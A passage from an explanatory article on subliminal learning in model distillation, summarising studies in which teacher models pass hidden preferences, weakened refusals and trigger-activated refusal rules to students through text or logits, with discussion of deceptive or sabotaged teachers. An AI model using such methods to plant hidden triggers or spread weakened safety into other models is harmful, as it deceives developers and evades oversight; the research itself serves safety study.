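Nobody on the team has tested either idea, and the experiments on Korean and arithmetic don't establish them. In those experiments, the researchers knew what they wanted to remove and had trained the teacher to suppress it on exactly that kind of text. A deceptive model might behave badly only in situations its developer hadn't thought of, and the distillation prompts would probably miss those situations too. Timing is also a practical obstacle because, according to the researchers' post, laboratories typically distil before post-training, when the teacher has few refusals to pass on.

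Lee's argument also relies on the claim that hidden traits pass from teacher to student only when both start from the same weights. That claim comes from research on a different problem, and later experiments have weakened it.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the remaining lists. The student started from the same base model and never saw the instruction, yet it often acquired the preference for owls. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues repeated this with about 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats. One student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of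 the time.

Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation depends on the shared starting model, and a simplified version is fairly short. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small step d. On any prompt, its logits then change by roughly Jd, where J is a matrix that describes how the logits respond to small changes in the weights. A student that still has the original weights has the same J. If it trains to reduce the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own is:

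d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the prompt is about, and it can transfer the preference for owls along with everything else that d changed. A student with different weights has a different J, and its logits differ from the teacher's for many unrelated reasons. Transfer might still happen, but this argument is no longer a reason to expect it.

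The argument concerns full outputs. Sampled text gives a noisier version of the same signal, so the effect should be weaker but needn't disappear. Schrodi and colleagues reported that biases do pass through sampled tokens, even when the samples don't leak the teacher's logits. According to Feng and colleagues, Schrodi's team traced the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different biases would continue a text differently.

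### How much weakened refusal gets through

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König and colleagues tested whether a loss of refusals could pass from teacher to student through harmless text. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each as both teacher and student. They weakened each teacher's refusals by subtracting its refusal direction at five strengths, then collected its answers to up to 1,000 benign prompts. Every student trained only on written answers, including a control student that trained on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

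The teachers used greedy decoding and gave one answer to each prompt, so the students couldn't infer the teachers' probabilities from repeated samples. Weakening the refusal direction could change the training text only where it changed the most likely token. Any transfer under these conditions supports Schrodi and colleagues' claim that logit leakage isn't necessary for transfer.

König and colleagues express the result as a transfer ratio:

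τ = (treated student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

The rates measure harmful compliance. A ratio of 0 means that none of the teacher's loss of safety transferred to the student, and 1 means that all of it did. For the most heavily altered Qwen teacher, the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61.

| Strength of weakening | None (control) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
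|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama teacher | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Llama student | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama transfer ratio | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen teacher | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen student | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen transfer ratio | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The table leaves out the mildest setting because the teachers had changed too little there to give a meaningful ratio. The Llama students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals. The control students hardly changed, so the loss of safety that harmless fine-tuning can cause doesn't explain these results.

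The test had only 100 harmful prompts, and one model, GPT-4.1, judged every answer. The 95% confidence interval for the Llama student at a strength of 0.20 is 17.5% to 34.3%, which is clearly above its control, but the exact ratio is uncertain. At the highest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's answers on the safety test were degenerate, so the ratio of 0.25 at the previous setting is more reliable than the 0.32 at the highest.

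All the students also trained with 4-bit weights and rank-16 LoRA adapters, which restrict how the model can change. Feng and colleagues found that such restrictions strengthen subliminal learning. With the same number of training examples, a student with a rank-1 adapter reached the 87% preference for cats, while a student whose weights were all free to change named the cat only 3% of the time. König and colleagues' ratios might therefore be lower with full fine-tuning. But Feng and colleagues also cite a study in which full fine-tuning passed on a trait from a teacher with altered activations, the kind König and colleagues used.

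The trait may also have been partly visible in the teacher's answers. König and colleagues removed repetitive and failed answers but didn't filter out signs of carelessness. A teacher with weakened refusals may give fewer warnings or sound more eager, even when answering harmless questions, and a student could learn this by ordinary imitation. They also didn't subtract a random direction of the same size, which would have shown whether any disturbance of the teacher makes its students less safe.

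### Students with a different starting model

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models with different starting points. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this more systematically with Pythia, a family of small research models whose versions differ in starting weights and in the order of training data. They trained student models on number lists written by a teacher model with a favourite animal. For students that exceeded every control, the right-hand column below gives the increase in that animal's probability over a matched control.

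| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits can therefore transfer without a shared starting model, but most students without one picked up nothing detectable from the text, and the rest usually picked up very little. The strongest transfer between different models also often came after long training that damaged the students' general ability to predict text.

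Sharing a model gave less of an advantage when students trained on logits than when they imitated outputs. Tang and colleagues ran on-policy distillation on ordinary web text, using a teacher with a preference for bears. All the students gave bears a higher probability than their controls did, whether or not they shared starting weights or data order with the teacher, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. In a wider test that included larger Pythia models and two generations of Qwen, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The output-imitation and logit experiments also differed in how the teachers acquired their preference and in the text the students trained on, so the use of logits may not explain the whole difference in results.

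Much of what passed through the logits was also not well hidden. The researchers had removed animals from the text, but the teacher still gave animal names a raised probability at many positions. When they kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply. Some remained between copies of the same model, but almost none from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. Logits seem to have removed the need for a shared model largely by exposing the student directly to the trait.

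Other results are mixed. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, in all eight comparisons, a Pythia student from a separate pretraining run acquired a trait at least as strongly as a student that shared the teacher's starting weights. It attributes this to models trained on similar data learning similar token representations. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen teacher instructed to identify as GPT passed that identity to a Gemma student, although the researchers had excluded every mention of the name. Preferences for animals and plants passed between the two families more weakly.

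*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) found no transfer in two pairs of Qwen models without a compatible ancestor, despite large differences between teacher and student. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. These studies used different traits and kinds of text, so they don't yield a single rate of transfer. But they show that a developer can't assume a different base model will block every hidden trait.

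### A hidden refusal that passes through logits

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared distillation through text and through logits using refusal, a behaviour closer to safety than favourite animals or assumed names. They trained teachers to refuse ordinary requests whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then trained students on the teachers' responses to ordinary instructions, with no triggered examples. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the students' training data contained the trigger and the refusal.

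| Student (teacher) | Before training | After training on text | After training on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (same model) | 0% | 3% | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (Qwen3-1.7B) | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemma 4B (same model) | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B (Gemma 4B) | 1.5% | 0% | 56.5% |

The figures are the share of triggered prompts that each student refused. They are for the most successful of four triggers, which consisted of common words such as "name", "difference" and "many". Many ordinary instructions contain one or two of these words. The teacher may have become slightly more likely to refuse those instructions, which would appear in its logits but hardly ever in its text. When the students learned from lists of numbers instead, the average refusal rate rose only to 5%, even with logits.

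Some changes did pass through text. Mansurov and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and had it write lists of numbers. Qwen3-0.6B scored 56.3% on the test after training on those lists, compared with 47.4% after training on lists from a teacher that hadn't been fine-tuned on the questions. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on a benchmark shifts a teacher's probabilities in many places, while a trigger changes them only when it is present.

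A teacher that behaved normally on every training prompt still passed on a hidden rule through its logits, which casts some doubt on Lee's conjecture about deceptive models. The students were pretrained models from the teacher's own family, so a student starting from random weights might not have learned the rule. But the smaller students learned it even though they couldn't have shared the teacher's exact starting weights. Someone who suspected a teacher of hiding something would have reason to train a student on its text rather than its logits.

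### What this means for outsiders

Conditions for hidden transfer are least favourable when a company trains Qwen on Claude's answers, because the company has only text to train on and starts from a different model. Qwen can learn what the text shows, including any refusals and warnings, but it will probably acquire little of Claude's caution beyond that, and little of any hidden flaw. This somewhat supports the American companies' prediction that copies will lose safety, at least for copies trained only on coding and reasoning.

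Tang and Yen's experiment is the main reason for doubt. Their Qwen teachers' attitudes to harming people influenced students trained on the teachers' science and mathematics answers, even IBM's Granite, which is from a different model family. Written reasoning can show more habits of judgement, such as checking for risks, than a list of numbers can, and a student can copy those habits without having the teacher's weights.

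By contrast, someone who downloads an open-weight teacher can use its logits, and may choose a student from the same family because the vocabularies match. Both choices make the student more likely to pick up the teacher's traits, including a sabotaged model's faults as well as a safe model's caution. The same applies to developers who distil within their own model families.

König and colleagues could test whether the effect reaches students with a different starting model from the teacher's by training Qwen students on the weakened Llama teacher's answers, and Llama students on the Qwen teacher's. If the students' refusals weakened about as much as before, the cause would probably be something in the wording that any model can learn. If they barely changed, the measured ratios would apply mainly to students that share the teacher's starting model.
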